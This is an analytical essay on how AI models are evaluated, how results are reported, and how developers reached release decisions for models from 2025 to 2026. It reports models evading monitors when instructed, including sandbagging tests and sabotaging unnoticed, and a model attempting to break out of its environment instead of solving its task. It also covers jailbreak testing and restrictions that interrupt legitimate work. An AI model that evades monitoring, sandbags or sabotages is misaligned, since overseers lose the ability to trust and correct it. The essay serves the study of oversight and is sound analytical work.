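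The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also tests models but does not decide whether they are released. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It interprets its results more freely than its British counterpart does. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones and reported shortcomings and risks in the Chinese models. One test measured how often a model repeated misleading narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. The White House had asked the center to look for such narratives in its AI Action Plan, published two months earlier.

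The center asked American models the same questions, and its counts may well be accurate. But politicians had decided which kind of bias mattered before testing began, and the center does not seem to have tested any model for repeating the U.S. government's talking points.

METR comes closest to giving a verdict. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report which concluded that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the argument, agreed with the conclusion, and explained which parts it found weak. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions several such reviews over the past year. METR judged Anthropic's estimate of the risk, not whether the models' benefits justified it, so it left the decision to Anthropic. A reviewer of the argument can tell a manager that one step is unsound, which a table of scores would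 not show.

### What refusing a verdict achieves

If the British institute certified a model as safe and a criminal then used the model to shut down a hospital, the developer could point to the certificate. Without a certificate, the developer has to defend its own decision to deploy the model, and the institute keeps its reputation because nobody can accuse it of having approved the model.

Withholding a verdict probably also helps the institute get access to unreleased models. Developers choose whether to let outsiders test these models, and a company has less reason to refuse a body that reports scores than one that might call its product unsafe. The institute's restraint therefore also suits the companies it tests.

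The public may still mistake a test for an approval. A developer can truthfully write in its system card that the institute tested a model before release, and many readers will assume that the model passed. The institute doesn't pass or fail models, and since it publishes only some of its results, readers often can't check how the model did.

The institute has also wanted to help set the standard others use to reach a verdict. In 2024 it said it had begun to identify capability thresholds and eventually hoped to define in advance which test results would count as above each one. Ideally, it said, the thresholds would mark abilities likely to lead to "unacceptable outcomes" unless someone reduced the risk. Reporting that a model is above such a threshold comes close to calling it unsafe without further safeguards. Like the Red Book's defaults, these thresholds seem a reasonable place to make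 the value judgement, provided that governments agree on them openly.

### What evaluators still have to choose

An evaluator that gives no verdict still has to choose which harms to test for. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute described an experiment in which testers invented teenagers with different backgrounds and asked a language model to recommend careers for them. The model suggested diplomat 93 per cent of the time for a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents. When the parents were less affluent, it suggested diplomat 13 per cent of the time and usually suggested historian.

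In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, objected that this would leave many harms to people unaddressed. Both sides could accept the figures of 93 and 13 per cent. They disagreed about whether a government with a limited number of testers should use them to study class bias or weapons and cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute could not settle that disagreement by refusing to call models safe.

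Evaluators also choose how hard to try. If the testers who needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak had stopped after one hour, they would have reported that the newer model's safeguards held.

The AI Safety Institute planned to test models in stages. Testers would start with automated tests that take a few days, and bring in experts for several weeks only if the first results were worrying or surprising. This saves a lot of work, but if the automated tests miss an ability, the experts may never be called in to look for it. The institute acknowledged that it did not know how often that would happen. The results also depend on whether the developer gives testers a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse requests.

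Evaluators also choose what to withhold. In May 2024 the institute published results for several companies' models but identified the models only by colour. Basic techniques could get past every model's safeguards, but a hospital choosing between the models could not tell which was which. The institute may have had good reasons, since it restricts commercially sensitive results and keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game them. But someone had to weigh the hospital's interests against the developers', and readers could not see how they did it.

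Before the institute's testers get access to a model, they draft their report, including the kinds of headline claim they expect to make, and colleagues review it. This is a good safeguard against testers choosing flattering or alarming words once they know the score. Outsiders would find it more reassuring if they could see the draft.

### Reporting forms, field by field

Evaluators could avoid some of these problems by explaining their choices. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a form with six fields:

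- who the evaluators are
- what they tested, and why
- how they tested it
- what access, time and money they had
- who chose and paid them
- who reviewed their work

In every field, evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

Staufer and colleagues used the form to score 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. Thirteen did not describe the evaluators' access or resources. Seventeen left out how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest and their contracts. None described what would make its findings out of date, such as a major update to the model.

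The three reports that included anything about selection or contracts all came from developers, and they mostly described the people hired to provide a human comparison. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research (another organisation that evaluates AI models) and the British institute, which wrote two of them with its US counterpart, all scored zero in this field. Outside evaluators' main advantage is their independence, but these reports left out the information readers need to judge it.

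The sample is small, and the scores measure only how fully a report describes the work. For example, an evaluator who stated that nobody had reviewed her tests, and explained why, would get full marks for that part of the form.

In 2026 the British institute and its counterparts abroad, a network of ten members that includes the United States and the European Union, published their own guidance. Canada's industry department (ISED) wrote one part of it, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact version and settings of the model, the uncertainty in the results, and any relationship with the developer. It also directs them to a report template from the US center.

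ISED also advises evaluators not to publish instructions for making weapons, methods of getting past safeguards, or test questions that could end up in a later model's training data. But they can give a developer full details of the weaknesses they found, and share some sensitive results with governments. When they keep a set of questions secret, they should still describe how they created and checked it.

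The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* covers automatically scored tests. It recommends that evaluators record whether safeguards were on, and why, along with each change they made to the prompts. It also advises them not to refine their prompts on the questions used for the final score, since this can make a model look more capable than it is. The guide excludes the interpretation of results, but value judgments still come into it. Its example is software that screens job applicants, which a company might tune either to miss few strong candidates or to let through few weak ones. This is the same choice between two kinds of error that Rudner described.

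*Evaluation Cards*, by a group of researchers called the EvalEval Coalition, tries to save evaluators paperwork by filling in much of the form automatically from public data. Each card shows whether someone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score can be compared with others. The designers assign no grades or pass marks and, like the British institute, leave the judgment to readers.

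*Evaluation Cards* applied its cards to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of these results, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For the typical benchmark, public information filled only 10.7 per cent of the card, and no benchmark had a link to a plan registered in advance.

Outside evaluators disclosed somewhat more of their settings than developers did. In 180 cases where both had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, the outside evaluators gave 16.6 per cent of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none. Such cases are rare, because 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the designers' 5 per cent limit in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due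 to chance, which the limit does not account for.

These figures come from all kinds of public benchmarks, many of them unrelated to safety. The settings most often missing were purely technical, such as the maximum length of an answer. A developer could report them all without explaining why it tested for cyberattacks but not for surveillance. The table separates the fields that reveal value judgements from those that mostly record method.

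| Field | Who asks for it | What readers learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and intended use | Staufer and colleagues, ISED, *Evaluation Cards* | Which harms and users the evaluator thought important |
| Assumptions about attackers and about good performance | Staufer and colleagues | Whom the evaluator feared, and what counted as success |
| Time, money and access | Staufer and colleagues | How much effort somebody thought was enough |
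| Selection, payment and other ties to the developer | Staufer and colleagues, in part ISED | Whose interests might have influenced the other choices |
| Model version and settings | ISED, *Evaluation Cards* | Method |
| Confidence interval | ISED | Method, apart from the chosen level of confidence |

A form can require an evaluator to state her reasons, but it can't ensure that they are good. A reader who disagrees will know what to object to, but will still need some influence over the developer to change anything.

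### Who chooses, pays and publishes

A developer can influence an outside evaluator's findings without interfering in the tests, if it chooses the evaluator, pays for the work or controls what the public sees. In its August 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required the right to approve the text, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. OpenAI had this control over publication even though METR was fairly independent of it financially. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they have given it free access to models and computing credits.

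After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's Altman promised the same. On 29 September both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages developers to use independent evaluators.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the company financially. Accenture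 is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it has a reason to avoid embarrassing a partner whose products it hopes to sell to its own clients.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, looks more independent. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes its terms. OpenAI followed a month later with a considerably different arrangement, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* give some of the terms for Apollo, and thezvi quotes others.

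| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert human control |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo may speak to employees OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others |
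| Off limits | Customer data, privileged legal advice and usually the design of the models | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Control of publication | No veto, but Anthropic can redact material in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| If they disagree | METR can say publicly that the redactions are excessive | Apollo can explain how redactions limit its conclusions |

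Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

Critics think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem really free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

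The other agreements vary. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators will learn less from OpenAI's staff, whatever the reason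 for the dismissals.

### Is it better to be inside or outside?

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access. Outsiders have usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release, too late to observe what earlier versions did, and the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and what it does when one misbehaves, which nobody can find out by testing the model alone. Apollo stands to gain from the arrangement it recommends, but its argument is sound.

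The argument for keeping evaluators at a distance is that people who spend months in a company's office come to depend on its goodwill. They hear the company's reasons for its decisions every day, and they may want to be invited back. Their confidentiality agreements also limit how they can warn the public if they find something alarming.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers and a bank can't remove them, while an AI company can end its arrangement with evaluators or decline to renew it.

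A government institute is more independent of the companies because taxpayers pay its staff. But it still needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models, and a minister, who may also have an interest in the results, can change what it studies, as happened in Britain with research on bias.

Evaluators need access mainly to gather facts, and independence mainly to choose questions and publish answers. On paper, METR's arrangement at Anthropic combines access and independence better than Apollo Research's at OpenAI, where the two sides agree on the claims in advance. Apollo favours working from claims, and its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify what developers say about safety and publish the result. An evaluator can say whether a claim such as "training did not incentivise subversion" is true without saying whether the company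 should release the model. However, a company may offer only claims it expects to survive testing.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to find out how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce will therefore examine what OpenAI chose to measure as well as the scores.

These projects are too new to have produced much evidence. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have promised to delay a release because of what its embedded evaluators find.

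## What the release decisions of 2025 and 2026 show

Embedded evaluators started work only in late 2026, so they had no part in earlier release decisions. The developers made those decisions themselves, and their system cards describe, in varying detail, how they got from test results to a release.

### Claude Opus 4 and "cannot rule out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. At the time its policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological weapons or similarly dangerous ones. ASL-3 included software that checks requests and answers in real time and blocks a narrow range of dangerous ones. It also included more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop thieves from copying the model.

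Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the control group an average of 25 per cent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent. Anthropic had decided that the risk would remain acceptable if scores with a model were up to 2.8 times the control group's, and that scores five times as high or more would mean significant added risk. The Opus 4 group scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and every participant made critical mistakes.

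Opus 4 had passed by that measure, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. This was sensible with such small groups. The control group's score had a margin of 13 points either way. If its true average had been 20 per cent instead of 25, a score of 63 would have been a 3.15-fold improvement, which is over the limit.

Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one of two long virology tasks, above the 80 per cent that Anthropic had set as a sign that a model needs ASL-3. It scored 72 per cent on the other, in a middle range that called for more evaluation. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far short of the 27 that would have worried Anthropic. No formula combined these results, so somebody had to weigh them.

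Anthropic's testing team wrote a report, and a second team wrote a critique of it. Both documents went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who decided to release Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action" and Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2.

Getting from the evidence to this decision required a judgement about the burden of proof. Anthropic explained that its policy called for stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had therefore decided in advance that doubt should count against the model. If the policy had called for ASL-3 only after a firm finding of danger, the same test results would have allowed a release with weaker safeguards. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether Anthropic's evaluations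 supported its decision. The best answer is that they did if the developer has to prove that its model is below the threshold, but not if somebody else has to prove that it is above.

No test rules out a danger with certainty, so an evaluator who writes "cannot rule out" means that more doubt remains than she is willing to tolerate. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 64 per cent on the two virology tasks, which also put it in the middle zone, yet Anthropic determined that it did not need ASL-3. This was probably right, since Sonnet 4 had helped people much less in the planning trial. Some doubt remained about both models, but Anthropic treated it as large enough to act on for only one of them. To check that choice, a reader would need to know how probable Anthropic thought each danger was.

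Anthropic had also made part of the decision before it had the results. It says in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections "even if we had not yet determined that they were necessary". It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to learn from using them. For Opus 4, the tests mostly confirmed this plan, although the system card describes them as informing the choice of safeguards. They made more difference to Sonnet 4, and they also allowed Anthropic to conclude that Opus 4 did not need the still stricter ASL-4.

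Preparing the safeguards early may have made the evaluation more honest. If the ASL-3 safeguards had not been ready, a finding of "cannot rule out" would have delayed the launch, and everyone involved would have had a reason to emphasise the 2.53 and ignore the 83 per cent.

### ChatGPT agent and the problem of small steps

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs programs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed findings about its abilities in biology. Testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. It answered four, while an earlier model, o3, had averaged 1.5. On a set of questions about fixing laboratory experiments, it did no better than earlier models. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with it thought it could greatly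 help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

OpenAI warned that its tests showed only a lower bound on what the model could do. During some of SecureBio's tests, the product seemed to change, and it began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through a long series of steps. Its scores fell below o3's, possibly because of a setting rather than the model's ability.

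OpenAI's threshold for High in biology is that a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The company wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but decided to treat the launch as High and turned on the matching safeguards. Under its policy, the Safety Advisory Group recommends such a step and the chief executive decides.

OpenAI explained that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold and that several small improvements can together carry a model across. If a company dismisses any gain of less than 3 points on a test as minor, and each of its next five models gains 2 points, it will dismiss every gain even though the score rises by 10 points in total. OpenAI avoided this mistake, but it had to choose which small step to count as the crossing because no test result could determine that.

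The next month OpenAI used the same sentence about lacking definitive evidence in its system card for GPT-5. When a company repeats a precaution for each new model, it becomes a permanent classification, and nobody has to establish whether it is correct. Leaving that question open may be a sensible way to save evaluators' time. Anthropic has since said that when safeguards are already in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, because less depends on the answer. But the missing analysis becomes a problem if a manager later wants to relax the safeguards and nobody knows how much they were needed.

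### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, although its policy did not require it to. The model's *System Card* (2026) assesses four risks under that policy: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models, and AI that greatly speeds up research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and thought the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if anyone could use the model.

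The company was less sure of these conclusions than it had been about earlier models. Mythos Preview scored so well on many of the objective tests that they could no longer show how capable it was. Anthropic had to rely on performance trends and on what its staff said about the model, and it acknowledged that its conclusion "involves judgment calls". For example, the model had improved faster than the previous trend, which could have meant that AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic decided that the improvement had other causes, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

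Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model had proved able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, not because of any of these four risks. It gave access only to some organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic says in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The Responsible Scaling Officer had the final say on the risks that the policy covers, but Anthropic describes the decision to restrict access simply as its own.

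The tests showed that the model could find flaws, but not whether attackers or defenders would benefit more, because both can use the same skill. Anthropic judged that the benefit of giving defenders a head start outweighed what everyone else would lose by waiting.

Anthropic could call the risk of catastrophe low and still keep the model from the public partly because its policy reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The definition it uses for legal purposes, which OpenAI's document for regulators shares, is broader and would cover a single incident with more than 50 deaths. An attack that shut down a region's hospitals could easily meet the legal definition and fall far short of the one in the policy.

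The footnote seems to show both that the policy missed the most important danger and that Anthropic will be careful even when no rule requires it. The case also shows why evaluators should report more than the policy requires. If the testers had examined only the four policy risks, their report would have contained no reason to hold the model back.

Two months later Anthropic released one new model in two forms, both covered by a single system card. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Since the underlying abilities were the same, the two release decisions differed because of how far Anthropic trusted the users.

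### Claude Opus 5.5 and the meaning of "not reached"

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, much like the old ASL-3 threshold, covers models that can help people with basic technical training. The higher one, as worded in April 2026, covers models that can significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In September 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher. It had also placed Mythos Preview below the higher threshold, and that model's card shows how much interpretation the threshold requires.

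Anthropic asked specialists to question Mythos Preview at length and compare it with human experts of varying skill. They found it very good at pulling together published research, but poor at work that needed new ideas. It tended to over-complicate its plans and could not reliably tell which were feasible. In a separate trial, biologists with doctorates used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and every plan they produced had critical shortcomings. Experts, by contrast, could consistently produce largely feasible plans. But on an automated test of biological design, the model was the first to nearly match leading experts.

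A model can therefore match the best specialists at one part of the work and fall well short at another. Anthropic concluded that the weaknesses mattered more. This was an expert judgement about what holds weapons teams back, and a biologist who thought design was the hard part could have read the same results as a warning.

The threshold's wording was also a problem. Anthropic acknowledged that on "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such teams significant help, because they made people more productive in general. The company said it had meant much greater help, like having a world-leading expert constantly available, and that it would probably revise the text. The version in force by July fits that interpretation better, because its test is whether a model could replace the rare experts a team would need.

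The narrower reading had a basis in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which described raising a team of junior biologists to nearly the level of a world-class state weapons programme, so Anthropic did not invent it to excuse Mythos Preview. A threshold that every good chatbot crosses would also seem to have little use. But Anthropic settled what its threshold meant after it had a model's results, and an evaluator who read the threshold literally could have reported that the model had reached it on the same evidence.

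### GPT-6 Astra and its shelved successor

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that, after a few days of tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI tightened security and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

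Unlike Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI soon replaced "cannot rule out" with a firm finding. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws. The answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found ways through the defences of both. On 1 September OpenAI declared the model Critical.

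OpenAI did not say how many systems count as "many", and a company in a hurry might have argued that a browser and an operating system were too few. OpenAI took the more cautious view, even though this meant it had to have stronger safeguards.

In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Part of its evidence was that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have about a 36 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915⁵). This overstates the danger, because further filters and monitors back up the refusals. But OpenAI's policy sets no limit for such a figure, so the advisory group and the chief executive have to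 judge whether the risk is low enough.

OpenAI released Astra two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. Everyone else got a version with stronger restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned these restrictions might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The company was accepting more false alarms to miss fewer attacks, which is the trade-off in the error-cost rule.

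OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, which counted against releasing it. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and Astra is better at controlling what it writes there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI was relying on the same kind of monitoring as a second line of defence.

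OpenAI released Astra anyway, because the model had evaded monitoring mainly when testers instructed it to, and in other tests it broke security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone more worried about what the model might do in untested situations could have decided to wait. OpenAI published the finding about evading monitoring prominently, so readers can accept its facts and still disagree with its decision.

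Later in September OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal alignment tests. For Astra, the company had introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. A capability threshold does not explain the decision, since none of the three areas in OpenAI's framework covers alignment. With a test like this, whoever sets the pass mark makes the deployment decision in advance, and an evaluator who reports a failure also stops the model.

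Outsiders can learn much less from a shelved model than from a released one. A developer normally publishes a system card at launch, so the public may not see test results for a model that isn't launched. Without those results, outsiders can't compare GPT-6.1 with Astra or work out how large a failure it takes to stop a release. OpenAI's later safety cases and safety reviews concern how it will decide about future models and don't report what it found in the shelved model.

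### Reports that come after the decision

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later, in April. Google's managers may well have read the test results before the launch, but the public card came too late to influence the launch decision. An outside biologist who found a mistake in the card would have had to persuade Google to restrict a model that people were already using. The Red Book committee wanted outside review to come before a decision, for much the same reason.

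The card could still help with later decisions, such as whether a bank should use the model or whether Google should offer it more widely. Other developers have published cards on launch day, but this gave outsiders no more chance to object.

| Model | When the developer decided or acted | When it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Launch in March 2025 | Model card in April 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Stronger safeguards planned after the launch of Sonnet 3.7; release in May 2025 | System card in May 2025; report on the risk of sabotage in October 2025 |
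| Claude Mythos Preview | Widespread internal use from 24 February 2026; access for partners in April | System card on 7 April 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards judged sufficient by 1 September 2026; release on 3 September | System card on 3 September, with changes on 9, 22 and 29 September |

Anthropic first deployed Mythos Preview internally. The company was worried enough about it to hold a 24-hour alignment review before most staff could use it, which it had never done before. The model passed, and Anthropic published the system card 42 days later. By then Anthropic had discovered oversights late in its evaluation process that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and to trust its monitoring too much. The staff who approved internal use in February could not have taken these discoveries into account.

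Six days after launching Astra, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say more about the limits of its alignment tests. It added that an absence of observed failures does not show that a model will be reliable in other settings. In one of those tests, Astra had never tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 56 per cent of cases. OpenAI deserves credit for making the correction and dating it in the card's change log, but people who read the card on the day of the release saw a more reassuring account of the evidence than people who read it a week later.

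The longest delay between release and report was deliberate. On 26 October, five months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) finished its pilot report on the risk of the model sabotaging people's work. Anthropic wrote it as practice for later models and described it as "not currently load-bearing" under its policy, because Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold that would have required such a report.

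A late report can therefore still affect a decision about the next model. The results for Sonnet 3.7 led Anthropic to prepare ASL-3 before it tested Opus 4, and the company says it will use the findings on Mythos Preview when it releases later models. Earlier findings are useful when the next model resembles the last one, but less so after a jump in ability, when a developer most needs new evidence.

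### Did the findings change the decisions?

The best evidence that test results affected release decisions comes from May 2025, when Anthropic tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 at the same time, got different results, and gave them different safeguards. If Sonnet 4 had scored as high as Opus 4, Anthropic would very likely have used ASL-3 for both. It is much less clear that Anthropic would have released Opus 4 without ASL-3 if both models had scored low, because it had planned to protect its most advanced model whatever the tests showed.

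For the other releases there is no such comparison, only the company's explanation, written after it had decided. Anthropic says, plausibly, that it restricted Mythos Preview because of the cyber findings. But a company in its position that also lacked the computing capacity to serve every customer, or wanted to please a government, could leave those reasons out of the system card without making the card false. The card also doesn't mention anyone who argued for a wider release, if anyone did.

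The record is also skewed because developers publish most about models that someone gets to use. A reader who saw only the system cards would conclude that every evaluation leads to some kind of release, since even Mythos Preview went to partners.

We also cannot tell how much the wording mattered. The evaluators of Opus 4 could truthfully have written that its result in the planning trial was below the acceptable limit. Management might still have used ASL-3, since the safeguards were ready, or might have decided against it to avoid the cost. To find out, an outsider would need the minutes of the meeting, or a plan that management had signed before the trial began.
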